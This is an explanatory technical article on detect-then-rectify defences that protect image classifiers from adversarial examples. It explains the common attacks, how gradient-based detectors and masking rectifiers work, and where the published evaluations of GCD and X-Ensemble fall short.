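# Detect-then-rectify defences for image classifiers against adversarial examples

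## Adversarial examples and the two-stage defence

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture a label, such as "stop sign". A detect-then-rectify defence protects it from pictures that someone has altered to make it err, by adding a detector and a rectifier. The detector marks each incoming image as benign (unaltered) or adversarial (altered to cause an error). The rectifier then tries to recover the label each flagged image had before it was altered, usually by masking, which means erasing, replacing or adding noise to the pixels that seem responsible. Two examples, from overlapping research teams, are the Guided Complementary Defense (GCD), described in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2020), and X-Ensemble, described in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

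### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, represent a grey-scale image of h by w pixels as hw brightness values between 0 and 1, and a colour image as three times as many. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 3,072 numbers. A neural network turns these numbers into one raw score per class, and the softmax function rescales the scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest value. Below, F(x) is the label that classifier F gives to image x.

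Anyone who has the network's parameters can also use backpropagation to calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value rose a little. Engineers use gradients to adjust the network's weights during training, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image.

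### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it, usually by a change too small for people to notice. The attacker may choose the wrong label in advance (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack). Wang and colleagues also require that the classifier labelled the original correctly, since otherwise the attacker has achieved nothing.

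The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the network GoogLeNet changed its label to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple calculation to explain why such small changes are enough to fool a classifier. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of n input values, that the weights have an average size of m, and that an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker can raise the score by ε × m × n by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative one. The limit ε doesn't depend on the size of the picture, but n grows with it. With 3,072 values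 and ε = 0.01, the score rises by about 31 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why ordinary graininess in a photograph does much less harm.

Deep networks are not weighted sums, so this argument relies on an approximation. The evidence offered for it is an attack built on that approximation, which drove one CIFAR-10 network to an error rate of 87.15% with ε = 0.1.

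### L2, L∞ and patch attacks

An attack needs a limit on how much it may change, or the attacker could simply swap in a different picture. Write δ for the list of changes to the n values. The two limits that matter most here are

L2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L∞: the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

An L2 attack keeps the Euclidean length of the whole change small, while an L∞ attack keeps the largest change to any single value small and may alter every pixel. The two measures can rank the same changes differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives an L∞ size of 0.03 but an L2 size of about 1.7, whereas changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 under both. An L2 limit of 1 therefore allows only the second change, and an L∞ limit of 0.03 allows only the first. Carlini and Wagner note that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

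An adversarial patch does not have to be invisible. The attacker can change one localised region of the image in any way, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, but cannot change anything outside it. The region's area and position therefore limit the attack.

Five attacks recur in the tests of these defences. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step that changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point, and after each one brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the predicted label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises the size of the change plus a penalty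 that stays positive until the predicted label is wrong. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) takes its direction from the gradient and sets the size of the change separately, shrinking it when the image already fools the classifier and enlarging it when it does not.

Wang and colleagues use FGSM and PGD as L∞ attacks, and DeepFool, CW and DDN as L2 attacks. PGD has become the standard benchmark for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

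The attacks also differ in how far past the decision boundary they go. DeepFool, CW and DDN look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so their adversarial examples tend to sit just across the boundary, while FGSM overshoots it. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) reports the average L2 size of 1,000 successful changes per attack on CIFAR-10 as 1.139 for FGSM, 0.196 for DeepFool and 0.157 for CW. A rectifier that has to push an image back over the boundary therefore has much less distance to cover against CW than against FGSM.

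### Three attackers

A defence's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. An unaware attacker knows the classifier, including its parameters, but does not know that a defence exists. Such an attacker computes gradients on the classifier alone and submits the images that fool it.

A transfer attacker cannot see inside the target model, so they build adversarial examples on a substitute and submit those. The examples often fool the target too, though less reliably than they fool the substitute. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, a network mislabelled 89.4% of the FGSM examples built on it and 40.9% of those built on a related network trained differently.

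An adaptive attacker knows the whole defence and designs the attack against all of it. This is the hardest and most informative test, because a defence can stop existing attacks but fail against one designed to beat it. Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a classifier, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner had full access to the retrained networks and used stronger attacks, which found adversarial examples for 100% of the images.

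The literature mostly uses colours for these roles, but inconsistently. The GCD and X-Ensemble papers call the unaware attacker "grey-box" and the adaptive one "white-box", and X-Ensemble calls the transfer attacker "black-box". *Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes MagNet, an earlier defence that rejects the images it flags and cleans up the rest. It uses "blackbox" for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but does not know the defence's parameters, and "graybox" for one who also knows everything about the defence except those parameters. Morimoto and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who sees only the target's answers, and perhaps its confidence in them. A claim that a defence "resists black-box attacks" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition is being used.

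### Transforming everything, or rejecting what looks suspicious

One older defence is to transform every input before classifying it, for instance by compressing, blurring or smoothing it, in the hope of destroying the delicate adversarial change. This requires no detector, but benign images also lose detail that the classifier needs.

Wang and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy for total variance minimisation, a method that rebuilds each picture in a smoother form. On untouched images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 35% on CIFAR-10, and from 95% to 75% on pictures from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These figures come from a paper promoting a competing method, and more careful tuning might have improved them. Still, it is not disputed that the method lowers accuracy on untouched images, and where attacks are rare, these are nearly all the images a system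 handles.

The other older response is to run a detector and discard whatever it flags. Benign images that pass the detector reach the classifier unaltered, so accuracy on them is unaffected. Flagged images get no label, and some of them are benign images flagged by mistake. This is tolerable in many settings. For example, a face-recognition lock can ask for a password instead.

Morimoto and colleagues give a case where detection alone is not enough. An attacker tampers with a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, and the car's detector correctly flags the image. If the car then discards the image, it has no stop sign to act on and drives through the junction, which may well be what the attacker wanted. Making the car stop whenever the detector flags something is also unsafe, because an attacker could then tamper with a speed-limit sign and bring the car to a halt in moving traffic. No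 fixed reaction to a flagged image is safe in both cases, because the right action depends on what the sign was before the attack. Morimoto and colleagues use "rectification" to mean estimating that original label. The example is a thought experiment, and a real car would also have maps and other sensors, but the same reasoning applies to any task in which doing nothing is itself a decision.

### The pipeline and its four paths

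Detect-then-rectify combines the two responses: detect first, then transform only what the detector flags. Wang and colleagues write it as a formula. Let Det(x) be 0 if the detector labels image x benign and 1 if it labels it adversarial, and let Rec(x) be the image after rectification. Then

output = F(x) if Det(x) = 0

output = F(Rec(x)) if Det(x) = 1

In both GCD and X-Ensemble, the F in the second line is in practice a copy of the F in the first, trained further on masked images so that it handles missing or noisy pixels better. Li and colleagues report that their copy does slightly worse than the original on benign images, so they use it only on images that the detector flags.

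An image can take four paths through this arrangement. The following numbers are invented to show how the paths add up. Of 1,000 images, 800 are benign and 200 are adversarial examples that all fool the undefended classifier. The detector flags 95% of the adversarial images and 5% of the benign ones. The classifier is right on 95% of the benign images that pass, and rectification gives the right label to 80% of all the images it receives.

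| Path | Images | Source of the label | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, passed | 760 | F(x) | 722 | 38 |
| Benign, flagged | 40 | F(Rec(x)) | 32 | 8 |
| Adversarial, missed | 10 | F(x) | 0 | 10 |
| Adversarial, flagged | 190 | F(Rec(x)) | 152 | 38 |

The end-to-end accuracy, the share of all images that leave with the right label, is 906 in 1,000.

The defence leaves a benign image unchanged if the detector passes it, so the 38 errors are ones the classifier would have made anyway. If the detector flags a benign image, the effect of this false alarm depends on the rectifier. Masking may do little harm if enough of the picture survives. The rectifier of Morimoto and colleagues treats every image it receives as adversarial and alters it until the label changes. If it succeeds on a benign image that the classifier had labelled correctly, the new label will be wrong. A detector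 that suits one rectifier may therefore flag too many benign images for another.

An adversarial image that the detector misses goes straight to the unprotected classifier. If the detector flags the image, it goes to the rectifier instead, and the defence succeeds only if the rectifier corrects it.

### Two ways to win

It follows that an untargeted attacker who submits an altered image x′, whose true label is y, succeeds in either of two cases:

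evasion: Det(x′) = 0 and F(x′) ≠ y

failed rectification: Det(x′) = 1 and F(Rec(x′)) ≠ y

In the invented example, 48 of the 200 attacks succeed. The detector catches 95% of the attacks, but 38 of the 48 successful ones were detected and then not rectified correctly.

Failed rectification also does not require x′ to fool the original classifier F. An attacker who knows the defence could submit an image that F labels correctly, but that the detector flags and the rectifier causes to be misclassified.

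Tests of detectors usually measure only evasion. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, test their detector with attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, which is the right standard for a detector on its own. Their "rectifier" corrects a network's internal features so that an old detector can work with a new classifier; it does not repair images. A pipeline that repairs images also needs testing with attacks designed to cause a wrong label after the repair, even if the detector flags them.

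The rule for counting successes matters just as much. Meng and Chen count rejecting an adversarial image as a correct decision, which is reasonable because MagNet discards the images it flags. Li and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful only if the label is wrong and the detector does not flag the image. But GCD relabels flagged images instead of discarding them, and the new label can be wrong. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the invented example would have 10 successful attacks out of 200 (5%), even though 48 images (24%) left the pipeline with a wrong label.

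## How gradients are used to find and mask altered pixels

GCD and X-Ensemble both calculate gradients at the incoming image. The detector uses them as evidence of an attack, and the rectifier uses them to rank the pixels, then masks the highest-ranked ones. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) first described GCD, under the name GRED, and gave a mathematical argument for why gradients should reveal an attack.

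### Input sensitivity

An attacker's gradient shows how the loss for the right label would change. A defender doesn't know the right label of an incoming image, so Li and colleagues calculate the loss for the label ŷ that the classifier has just given. This loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to ŷ. It is close to 0 when the classifier is sure and about 0.69 when p is one half. Each pixel value xᵢ then gets the score

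Sᵢ = |∂L / ∂xᵢ|

and the scores together form a sensitivity map as large as the image. The input sensitivity, S, is the L2 norm of the map.

Li and colleagues plotted S for images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. S was tiny for benign images and very large for adversarial images made with L2 attacks.

### Why sensitivity rises near the decision boundary

Take a classifier with two classes, m and n, whose raw scores are a_m and a_n. Suppose it picks m, so the margin d = a_m − a_n is positive. The softmax function gives

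p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

so the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), and its slope with respect to d is −1 / (1 + e^d), which equals −(1 − p). By the chain rule,

∇L = −(1 − p) × (∇a_m − ∇a_n)

S = (1 − p) × ‖∇a_m − ∇a_n‖

The second factor is the speed at which the margin changes as the pixels change. The first depends only on the margin, and it falls very fast:

| Margin d | p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
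| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

With more classes, the gradient becomes a sum over the classes k other than m, each contributing p_k × (∇a_k − ∇a_m). The weights p_k again add up to 1 − p, so a confident classifier still has a small gradient.

Adversarial images from DeepFool, CW and DDN tend to lie just across the decision boundary, so their margin is near 0. A benign image that the classifier labels confidently might have a margin of 5. If the second factor is the same for both, the adversarial image is about 75 times as sensitive as the benign one.

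### What the argument assumes

Nothing in the derivation keeps the second factor constant, though. It would have to be 75 times smaller near the boundary to cancel the effect entirely, which seems unlikely. But many benign images also have small margins. Compared with a benign image with a margin of 1, the adversarial image's advantage is less than twofold, and ordinary variation in the second factor could easily outweigh it.

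Sensitivity measures how unsure the classifier is, and attacks are only one cause of that. *GraN* (2020), which is meant to catch ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, uses a similar quantity. Its detector calculates the gradient with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels, takes the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) for each layer, and feeds the norms to a logistic regression that predicts whether the classifier is wrong. In a detect-then-rectify pipeline, ordinary mistakes and attacks need different treatment, since there is no obvious reason why masking pixels would help with an ambiguous photograph.

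The derivation also implies that an adversarial image well inside the wrong class, with a margin of 5, has the same factor of 0.0067 as a benign image with that margin, so the factor can't distinguish them. Attackers can produce such images by raising κ, the confidence setting in CW. *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore* (Zuo and Zeng, 2020) explains that a higher κ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label but requires a larger change to the image. Wang and colleagues left κ at the default of the software library they used, so their tests don't show how well X-Ensemble handles a high κ.

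Similarly, Li and colleagues found that images from FGSM and PGD, both L∞ attacks, had sensitivities close to those of benign images. They attributed this to the L∞ limit, which permits larger overall changes. However, the formula for S includes neither L2 nor L∞, and S depends instead on how far past the boundary the attack ends up.

An earlier experiment is consistent with that interpretation. In *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018), Finlay, Calder and colleagues rejected any CIFAR-10 image at which the gradient of the model's output exceeded a fixed threshold. They stopped each attack as soon as the label changed. The rule caught 96% of the PGD images and all of the CW images, but it also rejected 6% of the unaltered ones. However, their PGD attack limited the L2 size of the change, so the experiment differs from GCD's in both the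 norm and the stopping point.

Finlay and colleagues then added a penalty on large gradients to the CW attack. This version evaded the detector 78% of the time, but the median L2 size of its changes was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for ordinary CW. High sensitivity is therefore a property of the smallest L2 adversarial changes, and an attacker can avoid it by making larger ones.

The direction of a gradient might be informative as well as its length. *Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) used both the length of an image's gradient and its angle to the gradients of training images. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2020) used direction instead of length and reported an average AUC of 0.979 on CIFAR-10 over five attacks. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random benign one.) GCD and X-Ensemble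 both give their detectors whole sensitivity maps, so the detectors can pick up patterns of this kind as well as the overall size.

### GCD's two sub-detectors

GCD's detector consists of two convolutional neural networks. One receives the image, and the other receives its sensitivity map. Li and colleagues train both networks on benign images and adversarial versions of them. Each network outputs a probability that the input is benign and a probability that it is adversarial.

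The pixel network addresses the weakness just described. FGSM and PGD change the pixels enough for a network to detect, even where the sensitivity looks normal. CW and DeepFool leave barely detectable changes in the pixels but raise the sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, the pixel network did little better than guessing against CW, as did the sensitivity network against PGD.

To combine the two, GCD calculates the entropy of each network's answer. If a network gives probability q to "adversarial", the entropy is

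H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

which is 1 when q is 0.5 and 0 when q is 0 or 1. The answer with the lower entropy becomes the detector's output. Suppose the pixel network gives an image a 40% chance of being adversarial, with an entropy of 0.97, and the sensitivity network gives it 95%, with an entropy of 0.29. GCD then flags the image.

With only two possible answers, the rule selects the network whose output is further from 50%. This works if a network has low confidence on attacks it can't recognise. But neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, and then the rule discards a correct answer given with lower confidence.

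### X-Ensemble's five sub-detectors

Wang and colleagues instead start from methods for explaining a classifier's decisions, which score each pixel by its influence on the chosen label. An attack uses nearly the same numbers, since gradient descent changes a pixel more where the gradient is larger. They expect the influential pixels to lie on the object in a benign picture, such as the dog in a picture of a dog, and elsewhere in an adversarial one. This is plausible, but they support it only indirectly, by showing that detectors trained on maps of these scores work.

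X-Ensemble uses four such maps and the original image, with a separate convolutional network for each.

*Vanilla gradient* is the plain gradient of the predicted class's output with respect to each pixel value. It resembles GCD's map, but Wang and colleagues describe the output as a probability in one place and as a raw score in another. If the output is a raw score, its gradient does not contain the factor 1 − p, so GCD's argument about the boundary would not apply.

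*Integrated gradients* can measure a pixel's importance even when the classifier's output has levelled off. For example, a score might rise in proportion to a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, then stay at 1. At a brightness of 1 the gradient is 0, even though the pixel matters. The method moves in a straight line from a blank picture to the real one, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in the pixel. Here the average gradient and the change are both 1, so the pixel's importance is 1. Wang and colleagues use 50 steps, so this map takes much more computation than the plain gradient. The detector needs it for every incoming image, including benign ones.

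*Guided backpropagation* changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Most units in these classifiers are ReLUs, which output 0 for any negative input. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative gradients, so the map keeps only evidence in favour of the label.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* works backwards one layer at a time to divide the class score among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the score. If a unit has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its value, they receive 4 and 2. Wang and colleagues left the resulting map out for ImageNet because the code they had could not handle one of the networks.

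Each of the five networks classifies an image as clean, an L2 attack or an L∞ attack. A random forest then combines their outputs to label the image benign or adversarial. The forest is made up of decision trees, each of which puts its input through a series of threshold tests, and the trees vote on the label. Wang and colleagues chose it partly for its accuracy on mixtures of attacks, since no single sub-detector was best at everything. They also chose it because its output jumps at thresholds and so provides no gradient for an attacker to follow, although an attacker can still target the five networks that feed it.

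Later work has followed the same general approach. *AdvCheck* (2023) describes a detector that is a small, fully connected network trained on the gradients of benign and misclassified images. Each protected classifier requires its own detector.

### The masking rule

When the detector flags an image, the rectifier goes back to a sensitivity map to choose suspect pixels. Both defences mark a pixel as suspect if its score is greater than

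α × (max − min) + min

where max and min are the largest and smallest scores in that image and α is a setting between 0 and 1.

If an image has five pixels with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, setting α to 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the last two pixels are suspects. Raising α to 0.9 moves the threshold to 1.0 and leaves one suspect, while lowering it to 0.2 moves the threshold to 0.3 and gives three.

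By this formula, a larger α masks fewer pixels. Li and colleagues describe the opposite, writing that too small an α fails to remove the adversarial change and too large an α loses too much of the image. In the same passage they recommend a "masking rate" of about 0.3 to 0.6, so they may have varied the share of pixels masked and called it α. That would explain the text, but it would also mean that they didn't test the formula they give. Anyone rebuilding GCD has to guess whether 0.3 means masking 30% of the pixels or masking every pixel whose score lies above the bottom 30% of the range, which can be very different numbers of pixels.

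X-Ensemble's text has no such conflict, but its settings are odd. Wang and colleagues use α = 0.6 for Fashion-MNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothing), 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet. If the 3,072 scores of a CIFAR-10 image followed a bell curve, only about ten of them would lie above the threshold at α = 0.9. Real scores probably don't follow one, and a few extreme values would make the number even smaller. The threshold depends on the largest score, so one outlier can raise it above the scores of all the other pixels. In the five-pixel example, changing the top score from 1.1 to 5.1 raises the threshold to 2.6, and the pixel at 0.9 is no longer suspect.

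The two rules also treat signs differently. GCD uses absolute values, so a pixel counts as influential whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. X-Ensemble's formula has no absolute value. If the pixel at 0.9 had a score of −0.9 instead, the threshold at α = 0.5 would fall to 0.1. The weak pixels at 0.2 and 0.4 would then be marked as suspect, and the strong one at −0.9 would not. Wang and colleagues use absolute values when they explain the idea behind the detector, so their absence from the formula may be a notation error.

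X-Ensemble must also choose among four maps. Of the sub-detectors whose verdicts match the random forest's, it uses the map from the one with the lowest entropy. Low entropy indicates that a sub-detector is confident the image is adversarial, but its map may still be poor at showing where the changes are.

### What replaces a suspect pixel

Both defences give each suspect pixel a random chance of keeping its value, which X-Ensemble sets at one half. GCD replaces the other suspect pixels with random values drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the image's own pixels, which removes the attacker's values completely. X-Ensemble adds random noise to the existing values, with a mean of zero and the same spread as the image, so the attacker's values are still part of the result.

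The randomness makes the mask harder to predict. Zuo and Zeng raise the problem of predictable masks in another image-repair defence, which uses a map of the classifier's attention to choose the mask. An attacker who can compute the map knows where the mask will fall and can plan around it. With GCD and X-Ensemble, an attacker could still work out which pixels are suspect, but not which of them the defence will change.

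Because the masking is random, it can also turn one adversarial image into many differently masked versions. The designers use these, with the correct labels, to fine-tune the copy of the classifier that handles flagged images. Wang and colleagues got better results when they trained this copy on masked images from targeted DDN attacks, mixed with clean ones.

The rectifier combines the mask with extra training on many attacked images and their correct labels. This training may make the network resist attacks even without the mask, much as in adversarial training, where engineers train a classifier on adversarial examples.

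### The pilot test of masking

The direct evidence that attacks depend on high-gradient pixels comes from a small experiment that used neither random values nor a fine-tuned copy. Li and colleagues generated adversarial examples against VGG11, a standard 11-layer network, and set the pixels with the largest scores to zero. The attacks had the following success rates:

| Pixels set to zero | DeepFool | CW | DDN |
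|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Top 5% | 63.7% | 66.5% | 65.6% |
| Top 10% | 78.0% | 79.4% | 78.5% |

Masking 5% of the pixels undid roughly a third of the attacks, but masking 10% undid only about a fifth. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the damage that setting pixels to zero does to the image, and they see this as a reason to mask more carefully.

Wang and colleagues print the same figures for 0% and 5% but leave out the row for 10%. This omission makes the result look better than it is, because a reader would assume that masking more pixels helps more.

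The two papers also attribute the figures to different gradients. Li and colleagues rank pixels by the absolute gradient of the classifier's loss, while Wang and colleagues rank them by the vanilla gradient of the predicted class's output. If that output is a probability p, the two rankings by absolute value agree, because the gradient of −log p is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p, which is the same for every pixel. If the output is a raw score, or if the ranking keeps the signs, the two methods generally pick different pixels. The success rates match to three digits for all three attacks, which suggests that the papers describe the same experiment in different ways.

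The experiment also has no comparison with randomly chosen pixels, so it can't show that the gradients helped. Zuo and Zeng report something close to this comparison. They erased random pixels from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that their network had labelled correctly. Accuracy on these benign images fell from 100% to 35.9% with 5% of the pixels erased, and to 24.2% with 15% erased.

Randomly erasing 5% of the pixels made the network misclassify 64.1% of benign images. In the pilot, attacks still "succeeded" 63.7% to 66.5% of the time after 5% of the pixels were masked. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the networks differ and the pilot's pixels were not chosen at random. But masking may have removed nearly all of the adversarial effect, with the missing pixels causing the remaining errors. The rise at 10% would also fit that explanation.

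Zuo and Zeng then filled the holes by inpainting, which estimates missing pixels from their surroundings. Accuracy on benign images recovered to between 90.5% and 96.6%. The same random erasure and inpainting, which used no gradients, cut the success rate of CW attacks from 100% to between 3.1% and 7.1%. These attacks were targeted, and an image that no longer gets the attacker's label may still be misclassified, so these figures are not recovery rates.

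This makes the case for gradient-guided masking against L2 attacks weaker than the pilot suggests. CW images are so close to the decision boundary that many kinds of disturbance will move them back across it. Guidance might still let a rectifier mask fewer pixels and so do less damage, but showing this would require comparing guided and random masks of the same size, filled in the same way. The filling method matters a good deal. Zuo and Zeng's detector compares the classifier's outputs before and after the repair. When they replaced its inpainting with a median filter, its AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.916 in one of their two set-ups.

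Two of the claims behind the mask are also hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker keeps changing an influential pixel until its gradient is low, but also that the pixels with high gradients in the finished adversarial image are the ones the attacker probably changed. If the first claim holds, many of the altered pixels should have low gradients by the time the defender sees them. The attacker computes gradients on the original image and the intermediate images, while the defender has only the final image, and in a deep network the ranking of pixels by gradient can change between these images.

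### Masking a few pixels against an L∞ attack

The pilot used only L2 attacks. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, so there is no small set of altered pixels to find, and the same may be largely true of PGD. Masking could still work if a few pixels account for most of the attack's effect on the classifier.

Finlay and colleagues give the approximation needed to check this. Let g be the gradient of the loss. A small L2 step of size ε, in the most harmful direction, raises the loss by ε times the L2 norm of g. A small L∞ step raises it by ε times the L1 norm. It follows that pixel i contributes a share of

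gᵢ² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²) in the L2 step

|gᵢ| / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) in the L∞ step

In the five-pixel example, the two suspect pixels account for 91% of the effect of the L2 step and 74% of that of the L∞ step. A real image has thousands of values, and the top 5% account for much less. If the gradients followed a bell curve centred on zero, the top 5% would account for 28% of the effect of an L2 step and 15% of that of an L∞ step. The effect of an L2 step depends on the squared gradients, which gives the largest ones more weight, so a mask of a given size always removes at least as large a share of an L2 attack as of an L∞ attack.

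The further an attack overshoots the decision boundary, the more of its effect the mask must remove. An attack that went 10% further than necessary fails once the mask removes a little over 9% of its effect, which a 5% mask could do in either case. An attack that went twice as far as necessary fails only if the mask removes half. L2 attacks that look for the smallest change usually overshoot only slightly, while FGSM takes a step of fixed size and PGD can keep going after the label has changed. L∞ attacks are therefore harder to stop with a small mask, because they spread their effect more evenly and tend to overshoot by more. These estimates treat the network as roughly linear and ignore the disturbance from the mask itself, which may help or hurt the defence.

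The results of the full pipelines only partly agree. On CIFAR-10 images from untargeted attacks, X-Ensemble's accuracy was 41% for PGD and 74% for CW. Its detector had an AUC of 0.99 on those PGD attacks, so the low PGD accuracy was probably due to the rectifier, as the calculation would predict. However, GCD's rectifier correctly labelled 89.8% of untargeted PGD images and 87.9% of the CW ones. The extra training could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues preferred a copy trained on images from DDN, an L2 attack. If GCD's copy had trained on masked PGD images, it could have learned to classify them even if the mask removed little of the attack. Testing a fine-tuned copy on unmasked PGD images would separate the effect of training from that of masking, but Wang and colleagues did not report this test for X-Ensemble.

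## Tests of the detector and the rectifier separately

Testing the detector or the rectifier alone can locate a weakness that the accuracy of the whole pipeline would hide. Much of the published evidence on these defences comes from such tests, and most of it assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

### GCD's detector against an unaware attacker

Li and colleagues tested GCD's detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and pictures from 20 ImageNet classes. VGG11 networks classified the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with accuracies of 99.17% and 84.41% before any attack. A 152-layer network classified the ImageNet pictures with 95.25% accuracy. The tests used eight attacks, which were untargeted FGSM and DeepFool and both targeted and untargeted versions of PGD, CW and DDN.

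The table gives the AUCs on CIFAR-10. The last column is for X-Ensemble's pixel network, which Wang and colleagues tested against the same eight attacks.

| Attack | GCD, pixels | GCD, gradients | GCD, combined | X-Ensemble, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PGD, untargeted | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PGD, targeted | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepFool | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
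| CW, untargeted | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| CW, targeted | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| DDN, untargeted | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DDN, targeted | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

GCD's entropy rule matched the better of its two networks on every attack, even though the rule could in principle let a confident but wrong network override a correct one. The pattern was almost the same on ImageNet. On MNIST, the pixel network alone scored at least 0.99 on every attack, so the gradient network could add little.

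The gradient network's lowest score, 0.64 on targeted PGD, fits the argument about the decision boundary, because PGD can keep perturbing an image after it has crossed the boundary. The network's score of 0.95 on FGSM is harder to explain, since Li and colleagues found FGSM images about as sensitive as benign ones. But the network receives the whole sensitivity map and may have learned a pattern in it.

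The pixel network's scores of 0.50 look suspicious. A network that gives every image the same answer has an AUC of exactly 0.50, and X-Ensemble's pixel network, also a VGG11, reached 0.83 to 0.97 on the same attacks. The two papers probably used the same test images, because both also report three rival detectors on these five L2 attacks, and all fifteen of those scores agree to two decimal places. The gap therefore probably comes from a difference in training. If so, L2 attacks leave detectable traces in the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, and GCD's pixel network failed to learn them. The combined score would be just as good, but the claim that L2 attacks can be detected only in the gradients would lose most of its support.

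An AUC also gives little information about false alarms until someone fixes a threshold. Suppose that the detector's scores for benign and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the defender accepts false alarms on 5% of benign images. The detector then catches about 90% of attacks if its AUC is 0.98, but only about 32% if its AUC is 0.80. Real scores won't follow this model exactly, but it shows that a fall in AUC from 0.98 to 0.80 can mean a much larger fall in the share of attacks caught.

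### New attacks and transferred attacks

GCD's published results don't separate attacks used to train the detector from attacks that were new to it, but Wang and colleagues do. They call training "vaccinated" when the detector learns from images made with the same attacks later used to test it, and "unvaccinated" when the test attacks are different.

The vaccinated version of X-Ensemble's detector was trained on all eight attacks. Against an unaware attacker on CIFAR-10, its AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00 for each of them. For the transfer attacker, Wang and colleagues built the adversarial images on a substitute model with a different architecture, a Wide-ResNet. The AUCs for FGSM and PGD hardly changed (0.97 to 0.99), but those for the L2 attacks fell from 0.98 or 0.99 to between 0.79 and 0.82. On Fashion-MNIST, the AUCs for the L2 attacks fell less, to between 0.88 and 0.98.

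One possible explanation is that DeepFool, CW and DDN stop just past the substitute's decision boundary, while the target's boundary lies somewhere else. An image that fools both networks may therefore be well inside the target's wrong class, where the gradient is small. As this would predict, the scores of X-Ensemble's vanilla-gradient network fell on these attacks, from 0.89–0.99 to 0.70–0.80. However, the pixel network's scores also fell, to 0.60–0.89, so changes made for another network probably look different in the pixels too.

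Wang and colleagues argue that the fall does little harm, because transferred attacks fool the target less often. That would reduce the damage per submitted image, but an attacker who can submit many images may need only one to succeed. They also calculated these AUCs only on images that fooled the target and don't report how often transferred attacks did so, so the number of successful attacks that the detector misses is unknown.

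For the unvaccinated test, the detector trained on FGSM and DeepFool and then faced attacks it had not seen. Two further versions trained on only one of the two. The table shows their AUCs on CIFAR-10 against an unaware attacker:

| Training attacks | PGD, untargeted | CW, untargeted | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM only | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool only | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

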